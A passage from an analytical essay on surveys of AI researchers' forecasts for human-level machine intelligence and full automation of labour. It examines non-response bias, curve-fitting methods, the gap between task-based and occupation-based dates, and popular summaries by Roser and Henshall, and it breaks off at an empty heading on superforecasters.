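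The 10% dates, however, were slightly later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, whose respondents had given HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2036. The 2023 respondents were therefore more confident that HLMI would arrive by the middle of the century, but slightly less inclined to think it might arrive very soon.

These forecasts are averages of very different opinions. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one. Grace and colleagues explain that the larger sample narrowed the interval by making the average more certain, even though respondents' own forecasts had not converged.

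The team also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, for example, it would cover the rest in another twenty at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and very far from the 93 for FAOL. This check is rough because human-level performance in most areas of AI research would not amount to HLMI. Most respondents also thought progress in their area had sped up, in which case 19 years is too long.

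As in 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others. In 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures do not show that the regions' forecasts have converged. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field again made no significant difference.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern various outcomes deserved over the next thirty years, and 47% of those who answered chose "substantial" or "extreme" for near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless, though the group's date for a 50% chance of full automation was more than ninety years away. Respondents may have thought near-full automation could come much earlier, or they may have worried about it because it would be terrible, even if they thought it unlikely, and their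 answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

### Four occupations, and the last to go

Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast when machines would be able to do four jobs. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to do the retail salesperson's job first and the truck driver's next, giving the truck driver's a 50% chance within about twelve years. They expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics in 27 years, and machines to be able to do a surgeon's job after that and an AI researcher's later still.

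This order has little to do with how physical the work is. Driving a truck and operating on a patient both require physical action, but respondents put them at least 15 years apart. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, well before it could do a surgeon's job.

As in 2016, respondents expected HLMI to arrive before their own job was automated. They expected AI to be able to do a large part of that job sooner than the whole job, giving it a 50% chance within 19 years of conducting a machine learning study and writing it up well enough for a leading conference.

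All four aggregate dates were earlier in 2023 than in 2022, but by very different amounts. For the half of respondents who gave years for set probabilities, Grace and colleagues compared the average time until a 50% chance in the two surveys, leaving out the most extreme answers:

| Forecast | Reduction in years, 2022 to 2023 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
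| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation to be automated | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The forecast for truck drivers barely changed, while forecasts for the most distant events changed by decades. The intervals for those events are also very wide. For FAOL, the data are compatible with the forecast having moved earlier by 13 years or by more than 60.

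Over the longer period, however, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons than respondents had in 2016. Of the four jobs, only the AI researcher's got an earlier date. The forecasts for everyday occupations therefore don't show the steady rise in optimism about automation since 2016 that a reader would infer from the HLMI forecasts alone.

The "last occupation" in the table was one that each respondent had to name. The team sorted the 2023 answers into the categories of O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The most popular were

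- computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers;
- life, physical and social science, with 77;
- healthcare practitioners and technical healthcare work, with 56;
- management, with 49;
- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, with 39.

Computer scientists most often named computing and mathematics. They may be right, since they know the difficulties of their own work, or they may know too little about other people's work to see its difficulties. Building, repair and farming are missing from the top five, although they require dexterity and robots still struggle with much manual work. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also shown little interest in the physical side of work.

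### What changed between the two surveys

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude followed within months. Thousands of people signed public letters about AI's dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues list these events as background in the preprint of the 2023 results, but do not claim that any of them caused the forecasts to change.

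The wider range of conferences in the 2023 survey does not explain why the forecasts moved by 13 years for HLMI and 48 years for FAOL. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in 2022, so the team could compare them with the other respondents. The two groups' 50% dates differed by only about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL.

ChatGPT is a more plausible explanation, and forecasts for particular tasks give it some support. If impressive chatbots had changed researchers' minds, forecasts about language should have moved most. AI Impacts asked about 32 identical tasks in both years. In the half of the sample that gave years for set probabilities, forecasts for seven tasks became significantly earlier. Five of the seven tasks involved language: writing a bestseller, translating speech, transcribing speech, and answering two kinds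 of difficult question. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved furthest, by about six years.

The other two were creating a video of a scene from a new angle and building a two-legged robot that can outrun the fastest people, neither of which has much to do with chatbots. The expected date for writing a school essay, which ChatGPT quickly became known for, moved by little more than a year, and that could have been chance. Researchers may already have expected that ability so soon that there was little room for the date to move.

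Across all 32 tasks, the 50% dates came forward by one year on average, though 11 moved later. The big changes were in the vaguest and most distant questions, whereas researchers who had only concluded that AI was progressing faster would presumably have brought most dates forward in proportion. This pattern could mean the events of 2023 changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their technical judgement about any given task. It could also mean nobody has a firm basis for choosing between 2047 and 2060, so a fairly small change of mood can shift the answer.

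Respondents' views on the pace of progress in their own fields changed little. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their field than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016.

Part of the fall in the FAOL forecast may be a return from an unusually late date in 2022, when only 202 people answered the question and their forecast was 26 years later than the one from 2016. The 2023 date is 48 years earlier than the 2022 date but only 22 years earlier than the 2016 date. The HLMI forecast had no similar jump in 2022, so its fall is harder to dismiss. Even respondents who saw the question format that tends to produce later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

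The best way to find out what changed researchers' minds would have been to survey the same people in both years and ask those whose answers had changed to explain why. Zhang's team surveyed earlier respondents again in 2019 but reached too few to draw firm conclusions.

### The 85% who did not answer

In 2023 about 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not take part. If they thought differently from the 15% who did, the published dates are not those of AI researchers in general. Suppose that respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and that the others would have given it 30%. The average for everyone would then be

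0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%,

and the true 50% date would be well after 2047. A larger sample does nothing to correct this. With ten times as many invitations and the same 15% replying, the survey would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Public criticism, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, has focused on another finding of the 2023 survey, that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Grace's reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) therefore mainly defends the extinction figures, and only some of its evidence applies to forecasts about labour.

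Grace first argues that a 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but based on that analysis she expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Her argument rebuts the claim that AI Impacts did its work badly, but it does not show that the respondents were typical, because a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

The evidence about people who gave up partway is better, and it also covers the labour questions. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The question people skipped most often was about how many years it would take before machines could do an AI researcher's job, and 90% still answered it. In the 2022 survey, only 73% of respondents finished.

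Grace also cites the vague invitation as a safeguard against self-selection. The invitation did not mention risk, so it probably did keep people from choosing to take part because of their views on extinction. It gives much less protection for forecasts of HLMI, because it told people that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Someone convinced that machines will soon do everything might well find that topic more appealing than someone who considers it idle speculation.

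Such enthusiasts can't have had much effect, however, unless many of them took part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Even if every one of them had been certain that it would come by 2047, the average among the remaining respondents would still have been

(50% − 7.6%) / 92.4% ≈ 46%.

This calculation puts an upper limit on the influence of people with a special interest in the subject, but it cannot account for sceptics who ignored the email. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace thinks such refusals would have little effect on the results, but twelve people are too few to show how common they are.

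Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who replied to the 2023 survey and 589 who did not. The share of industry researchers among those who replied was 61% of the share among those who did not, and the equivalent figure for women was 66%. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with people's HLMI forecasts.

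Asia is the exception, where the bias makes the published date too late. About 39% of the respondents who gave an HLMI forecast and a region had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, their share should be about 46%. Adding those seven percentage points, with a date 11 years earlier, would make the average date less than a year earlier.

A comparison like this can only detect differences that appear on a researcher's public profile. If two professors in the same country have equally many citations, the one who expects HLMI sooner may be more likely to fill in the survey.

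Grace's most persuasive evidence concerns only extinction. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or a comparable disaster, 5%, as the whole group. Such people are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their views, so activists cannot be responsible for that median. Grace also calculates that the median would stay at 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried. The reply contains no similar test for the HLMI and FAOL dates, but AI Impacts could make one by reporting the dates given by people who had thought little about the timing of HLMI.

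The *FAQ* compares the 2023 survey with a survey of AI researchers' attitudes to AI and its risks, published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025. The 2025 survey had 53% more respondents, but only 4% of those contacted replied. According to AI Impacts, its organisers chose whom to invite by a method that was not transparent, did not report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently discarded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace was judging a rival survey, but the difference in response rates is large, and the AI Impacts survey invited every author from a fixed list of conferences, which makes it clear whom it is meant to represent. On these points, it is the better guide to what researchers think, despite having fewer respondents.

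Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and proposes paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If higher pay led half of a random group to reply, and their predicted dates matched those of the other respondents, there would be much less reason to worry about this bias.

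## Why questions about tasks and occupations get dates decades apart

In 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, and FAOL cannot come later. For any year *t*,

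P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The survey results break this rule. In 2023 the date for a 10% chance of FAOL was ten years later than the one for HLMI, and the date for a 50% chance was 69 years later. In 2022 the gaps were 21 and 104 years.

The wording should, if anything, have produced earlier dates for FAOL, because FAOL requires only that machines "could be built", whereas AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire asked for the probability of HLMI "existing". Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. But because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should still have agreed.

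The gap in 2016 was 75 or 77 years, depending on rounding. In the text of their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for FAOL 122 years ahead, in 2138. The abstract gives 120 years, apparently a rounded figure, which makes the date 2136. In publishing the 2023 results, they used 2136 in the text and 2138 in an appendix.

### From three answers to one curve

The gap might come from the way the researchers calculated the dates, not from what respondents believed. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 80. To estimate what that person would have said about other years, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, which gives a curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Its formula is

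*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to *t*/*θ*.

The shape, *k*, determines whether arrival is most likely at the start or becomes more likely later. The scale, *θ*, stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes it level off at 100%. If the respondent gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that minimise

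[*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁)]² + [*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂)]² + [*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃)]².

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found most of the fits acceptable but more than 15% extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers but was far from the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But the averaged forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through all three points, so poor fits cannot account for a gap of 69 years.

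The next step is to average everyone's curves, year by year. The effect is easiest to see with exponential curves, the gamma curves with *k* = 1, which assume that an event that has not yet happened is equally likely to happen in any year. If a forecaster's 50% date is *m* years away, the curve is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

Suppose that an optimist's 50% date is 10 years away, a moderate's 30 and a sceptic's 300. The number of years until each probability is then

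| Forecast | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Moderate | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Sceptic | 46 | 300 | 997 |
| Average of the three curves | 3.5 | 33 | 520 |

After 33 years, the optimist's probability is 90%, the moderate's 53% and the sceptic's 7%, which average 50%. The average reaches 10% early because of the optimist. It reaches 90% very late because, once the optimist and the moderate are almost certain, any further rise depends on the sceptic. The combined forecast therefore allows for arrival within four years but also for a wait of five centuries.

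Making the sceptic's date much later has little effect on the 50% date in this example. If the sceptic's date were 3,000 years away instead of 300, the average would reach 50% after 37 years instead of 33, but the 90% date would move from 520 years to about 5,200.

That robustness disappears when most forecasters are sceptics. With one moderate and two sceptics, the average reaches 50% after about 137 years. If both sceptics double their dates to 600 years, the average reaches 50% after about 250 years. Many more respondents were sceptical about FAOL than about HLMI, which helps explain why the FAOL date changed so much more between surveys.

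Adamczewski also tried taking the median of the curves each year instead of the mean. In the example with one sceptic, the median is the moderate's curve, which reaches 10% after 4.6 years and 90% after 100. In the real data, the median also rose later than the mean at first and then overtook it, for both HLMI and FAOL. The choice of method makes a large difference to the result, but Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median was better.

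For FAOL, neither average describes a typical opinion. Adamczewski analysed the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 and found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The 50% date of 2116 therefore falls between the two groups' views. Opinion about HLMI also varied widely, but it did not split into two groups like this.

### Dates beyond the last question

Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods, and for full automation of labour (FAOL) the longest period was 50 years. In the 2023 survey that period ended in 2073, so any later date for these respondents is an extrapolation.

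Suppose that one of them gives FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years. An exponential curve through that answer must satisfy

1 − 2^(−50/*m*) = 0.2,

so *m* = 50 / log₂(1.25), or about 155 years. The analysis has now assigned this person a 50% date in the 2170s, although nobody asked about anything after 2073. The person may have meant that there is a 20% chance of success within 50 years and that otherwise the thing is impossible. The curve cannot represent that opinion, since it assumes that full automation will happen eventually.

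The 50% date also depends on the choice of curve. The median answers to the FAOL question in 2023 were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. An exponential curve through the 50-year answer reaches 50% after 329 years. A gamma curve with *k* = 2 and *θ* = 94 years comes within about half a percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after 158 years. The gamma curve fits better, but three answers that stop at 10% are weak evidence about when the probability will reach 50%.

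The problem is worst for the most sceptical respondents. At least 15% of those asked for probabilities gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays close to zero until 2073 fits such answers, whether it rises in 2080 or in the year 5000. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the averaged FAOL curve reached 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than the published date, and 80% only in 2843. The 2843 date should not be read as AI researchers' own view.

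Few people wrote "never" when asked for a number of years. Each "never" counted as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, so fewer than 1% of these respondents can have written "never". But the form did not offer "never" as an option, and some people who thought full automation impossible may have written a large number instead.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

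AI Impacts calls its two question formats fixed-probabilities, in which respondents give years, and fixed-years, in which they give probabilities. Each respondent gets the same format throughout the survey.

In 2023, as in 2016, asking for years produced earlier dates than asking for probabilities. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents were asked for years and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities. Answers also differed for a retail salesperson's job. About 85% of respondents who were asked for years said machines would have an even chance of being able to do the job within 20 years, but when others were asked for the probability that machines could do it by then, the median was only 50%.

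One possible explanation, which the surveys do not test, is that people asked for a probability start from a low number because the event sounds extraordinary, while people asked for a year start from a date within their own lifetimes.

The format cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts used both formats for both questions. The median answers in 2023, before any curve-fitting or averaging of curves, were

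| Question format | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | 5 / 20 / 50 | 40 / 70 / 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of being able to do every occupation within 50. Extrapolation and averaging affect the exact size of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, but they did not create it.

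### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues write in the preprint of the 2023 results that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They list several possible explanations, and the surveys contain some evidence about each.

Respondents may have thought about adoption when they answered the FAOL question, even though AI Impacts told them not to. Grace and colleagues considered this possible after testing questions on researchers. The name "full automation of labor" encourages it, and in 2022 half of the respondents to this question were asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen". But AI Impacts told these respondents twice to consider feasibility, the second time shortly before the FAOL question. Those asked for an HLMI date saw the instruction only once before answering.

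Slow adoption could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected employers to keep hiring people for about seventy years after machines could do everything better and more cheaply. Licensing laws and customers' preferences might protect some jobs for that long. But a company that kept its human managers would have to compete with companies that used faster, cheaper machines as managers. The same respondents gave truck driving a 50% chance of becoming automatable within about twelve years, which would be early if they meant that the industry would have replaced its drivers by then.

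Another possibility in the preprint is that respondents included physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks. The term "machine intelligence" might well suggest mental rather than physical work. But when respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, their most common answer was computer and mathematical work. If they had put FAOL late because robots are bad at physical work, more of them should have named plumbers or roofers.

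The forecasts for an AI researcher's job are further evidence against this explanation. In 2023, respondents gave the job a later 50% date than HLMI, although it is a single occupation with little physical work. They also made this forecast before they reached the words "full automation of labor", so those words cannot have caused the later date. Something about occupations seems to produce later dates, even when the question concerns only one.

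The assumption about undisrupted science applied only to HLMI. If respondents expected a catastrophe to halt research, they could reasonably have given FAOL a lower probability. The average answers show how likely that catastrophe would have to be. Respondents gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years if science continued undisrupted, and FAOL a 25% chance within 50 years with no such assumption. Let *d* be the chance of a major disruption. If HLMI implies FAOL, then

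25% ≥ (1 − *d*) × 55%,

so *d* must be at least 55%. Respondents would have to think it more likely than not that a war, a pandemic, a ban on AI research or something similar would seriously disrupt science. Some may think so, and a few might expect AI itself to cause the disruption before it reaches HLMI. But the median respondent gave only a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The assumption may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

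The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents forecast when four occupations would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last and forecast that too. This made them think about a job that is hard to automate, and they could not consistently give FAOL an earlier date than that occupation. In the 2022 questionnaire, respondents forecast HLMI before anything else, and the questions about particular tasks came four blocks later. The 2016 survey used roughly the same order. People asked about "every task" therefore had to think of their own examples, and may have thought of easy ones or none.

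Respondents may have based their FAOL date on the occupation they had just named. That would fit the changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecasts for the last occupation and for FAOL both moved earlier by more than 30 years, while the HLMI forecast moved much less. Both of the larger shifts are very uncertain, however. Walsh's AI experts had also just classified 70 occupations when they gave a surprisingly late date for an easier standard.

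Respondents may also have understood "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts intended. In ordinary use, a task is a piece of work with a clear beginning and end, such as translating a letter or folding a shirt. A job also involves noticing what needs doing, choosing between conflicting demands and dealing with whatever goes wrong. Respondents who think of tasks this way could, without contradicting themselves, expect machines to be able to do every task long before they can do every job.

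AI researchers' forecasts about their own work support this reading. They expected AI to be able to carry out a study and write it up for a leading conference before it could do an AI researcher's whole job. The comparison is imperfect because AI Impacts set an easier standard for tasks than for occupations. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could get a system to do it within a year, whereas for an occupation, machines had to be better and cheaper than people. Even so, respondents apparently thought that an AI researcher's job involves much more than producing papers.

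The surveys offer little support for a more psychological explanation, that people are reluctant to accept what full automation implies. If machines can do every job, they can run companies, ministries and armies, and respondents who think of AI as a tool may put off that prospect by choosing a distant date. HLMI has the same implication, but the word "task" makes it less obvious. However, management came only fourth among the occupations that respondents expected to be automated last. More than half of respondents also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so they were probably not avoiding unpleasant thoughts about AI.

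Narrow readings of "task" and the order of the questions are the explanations that fit the evidence best, and both could easily contribute. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons and AI researchers has a much more detailed picture of what machines would have to do than one who has read only the words "every task". In the final version of their paper, Grace and colleagues dropped physical work and adoption from their list of explanations. They kept the order of the questions, the assumption about undisrupted science, and the possibility that people see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do.

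### One date for both questions

Adamczewski proposed treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of the same question and combining the answers. More people had answered the HLMI question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight, then took the median of all the curves. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced in December 2024 that the code is open source, so others can try different methods.

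Adamczewski's main reason was that people tend to repeat only one number, usually the one for HLMI. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the other 13 gave neither. AI Impacts had warned in 2022 that its headline figure used only the HLMI answers and was probably lower than an overall estimate would be.

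Grace and colleagues already average the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ by many years, so there is a precedent for combining the HLMI and FAOL answers. But the two formats are certainly used to ask about the same event, while HLMI and FAOL may be different events. If respondents took "task" to mean something small and well defined, the combined date of 2073 is halfway between forecasts of two different things and is not an estimate of when either will happen.

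The combined forecast usefully shows how much respondents disagree. For 2048, a quarter of the curves showed a chance below 1% and another quarter showed a chance above 60%. A reader who sees that range is less likely to treat 2073 as a prediction. For the narrower question of when machines could replace all human labour, the FAOL answers are more relevant than the HLMI answers because the FAOL respondents had at least been thinking about jobs. But their 50% date is less reliable because so much of it comes from extrapolation.

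### An experiment that could decide

In 2022, AI Impacts invited respondents to comment on how they had interpreted each set of questions and which considerations had mattered to them. These comments may help explain the gap between the dates. If people asked about FAOL often mentioned robots, regulation or war, and people asked about HLMI did not, that would suggest that the factor they mentioned contributes to the gap. However, the comments were optional, and people do not always know what influenced their answers.

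A randomised experiment would be more convincing. AI Impacts could change one feature of a question at a time and see whether the dates for HLMI and FAOL moved closer together:

| Explanation | Change to the survey | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Ask separately when machines could do every job and when they will have replaced everyone | The date for "could" moves close to HLMI |
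| Physical work | State in the HLMI question that tasks include physical work | HLMI moves later |
| Undisrupted science | Add the assumption to the FAOL question | FAOL moves earlier |
| Preceding examples | Ask about the same occupations before HLMI | HLMI moves later |
| Narrow "task" | State in the HLMI question that a whole occupation counts as one task | HLMI moves later |
| Reluctance | State in the HLMI question that tasks include running companies and governments | HLMI moves later |

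Several of these explanations could be partly right, so each change should be assigned to respondents independently. Some people would then see two or three changes and others none. The 2023 survey produced about 2,500 usable answers to the two questions. If half of a similar sample answered the HLMI question, about 620 people would see each change to it and another 620 would not. Groups of that size should be large enough to detect a shift of several decades.

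A further group should answer both questions, in random order. AI Impacts could then point out that HLMI seems to imply FAOL, and ask anyone who gave a later date for FAOL to explain why or change an answer. If people kept both dates and explained that a job is more than its tasks, that would show that the two questions measure different things and should not be combined. If most people instead changed an answer, the gap would be a framing effect, and the date they settled on would be a better estimate of what researchers think than either 2047 or 2116.

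## How Roser and Henshall presented expert opinion to the public

Many people know these surveys only through popular summaries. Two widely read ones are by Max Roser, founder of the website Our World in Data, and Will Henshall, who covered AI for TIME magazine. Roser first published *AI timelines* (2023) in December 2022, and the current version is dated February 2023. Henshall's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024) covered AI Impacts' 2023 survey in the month its results came out.

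Neither article is mainly about work, but both take their main survey date from the HLMI question, which is about tasks rather than jobs. A reader who wants to know when machines could do everyone's job will probably come away with the date for tasks.

### Roser's 1,128 forecasts

Roser uses "human-level AI" to mean a machine or network of machines that can carry out the same range of tasks as people. It could do the work of a translator, doctor, illustrator, teacher, therapist, driver or investor.

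The article's first chart covers 356 researchers from the 2022 survey. A line for each researcher marks the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing. Half the lines fall before 2061, and 90% fall within a hundred years. Roser describes each line as one expert's answer, but half the researchers gave probabilities rather than dates, so Charlie Giattino, the colleague who prepared the data, must have calculated dates for them.

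A larger chart combines the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 AI experts, 315 users of the forecasting website Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The experts are the 356 from 2022 and another 456 from the surveys of 2018 and 2019. Each source measured something different:

| Source | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
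| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Machines can do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI can do 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical person | 2068 |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Someone announces an AI system that passes a fixed set of tests | 2040 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software as consequential as the Industrial Revolution becomes possible and affordable | 2050 |

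The total of 1,128 makes the evidence look larger than it is, because the 315 Metaculus users contribute a single combined forecast.

Metaculus users are not AI experts, but the site tracks how accurate their forecasts are. The forecasting question requires one system to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as too strict, because a system that could do most office work might fail on the model car, and also too loose, because a system that passed every test might be unable to carry out a long project. The forecast was also unstable, moving from 2058 to 2040 between March and July 2022, according to a footnote in Our World in Data.

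Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain as a guide, and when that much computation would become affordable. She did not survey anyone. One of her hypotheses was that training would take as much computation as a brain performs by about age 32. The most aggressive date she found plausible was 2040, and the most conservative was 2090. In 2022 she moved her central date from 2050 to 2040. Her example of a transformative system was a "virtual professional" that could do roughly everything an educated person can do remotely, a hundred times faster and at similar or lower cost. It would have no body, so it could not do physical work such as the lifting a home nurse does.

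### Roser's conclusions and warning

Roser concludes that experts disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive and are very unsure of their own dates. It might take a very long time, or there might be little time to prepare. He also concludes that experts still agree on the overall picture, since most people who study the question see a 50% chance of transformative AI within fifty years.

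The surveys support the first conclusion well. In the second, Roser replaces "human-level" with "transformative", which is reasonable for his purpose. Machines that could do every task would surely transform the world, so anyone who expects them by 2061 should expect transformative AI by then too. But someone could expect transformative AI by 2061 without expecting machines that could do every task, because AI could transform the world while people still did much of the work.

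Some of Roser's wording is stronger than the data. He writes that the "huge majority" of experts see an even chance of transformative technology "in the coming decades". In his first chart, only half of the experts gave a date before 2061, and the share reaches 90% only after a century. The article ends by saying that people who study AI find it plausible that the transformation is "likely" within our lifetimes, but a 50% chance is too low to call likely.

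Roser also warns readers not to give the surveys too much weight, because experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its future. He cites Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. In a footnote, he adds the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed harnessing nuclear energy as "moonshine". Both men were too pessimistic, so a reader could easily conclude that experts mostly err in that direction.

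### Henshall's sequence

Henshall begins with the opposite error, an overconfident prediction that Herbert Simon made in 1960. He then cites Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Henshall presents AI's rapid improvement as a reason not to dismiss Legg as another overconfident pioneer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 on the American bar exam, in the bottom 10% of human candidates, and GPT-4 scored 298 a few months later, in the top 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also expected human-level AI or AGI within about five years.

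Henshall attributes this confidence to the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that training AI models with ever more computation and data will lead to AGI, with at most a few incremental technical advances along the way. The evidence for it comes from scaling laws, which relate the computation used in training to how well a language model predicts missing words. A typical scaling law has the form

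*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the amount of computation, *L* is the prediction error, and *L*₀ is the part of the error that no amount of training removes. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computation leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the removable error. Researchers can therefore predict the error of a larger model fairly well. The hypothesis needs a further step, from predicting words well to being able to do people's work.

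The research group Epoch turned the hypothesis into a forecast by assuming that an AI system that can reproduce a kind of text almost flawlessly can also do the work of producing it. Under this assumption, a system that reproduces scientific papers that well can replace scientists. Epoch's model put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2033. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, told Henshall that the group's own researchers tended to expect slower progress.

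Henshall illustrates the objection that language models only imitate the results of reasoning with an analogy to Russell Crowe, who played the mathematician John Nash in a film and would not have become better at mathematics by acting better. Epoch's researchers replied that language models also learn to reason as they grow. Later events favour Epoch on mathematics. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, includes among the year's evidence an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which imitation alone would not produce.

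The scaling hypothesis has held up well in other ways too. By July 2026, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. Wiblin had heard no better explanation for this than more data, more computation and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). Reinforcement learning is arguably an incremental advance of the kind the hypothesis allows. But it works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming, and Wiblin found that AI still struggled with messier work such as running a shop. This evidence also doesn't show that scaling language models will produce robots that can do physical tasks such as lifting a patient.

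Henshall next reports the 2023 survey, in which the forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and then the views of superforecasters, who were more sceptical. He introduces them through the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003 and found that the forecasts were often no better than chance. Superforecasters have done better, but Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told Henshall that there is evidence of their accuracy only for forecasts up to about two years ahead.

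Among the doubters, Henshall quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared claims of progress towards AGI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Henshall sets the remark beside Microsoft researchers' praise of GPT-4, but Dreyfus died in 2017 and so was not judging that model. Katja Grace gives a more useful account of the disagreement, saying that people differ over whether current methods are enough, how far away the goal is, whether something such as a shortage of training data will get in the way, and how quickly the world can change.

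### The superforecasters' date

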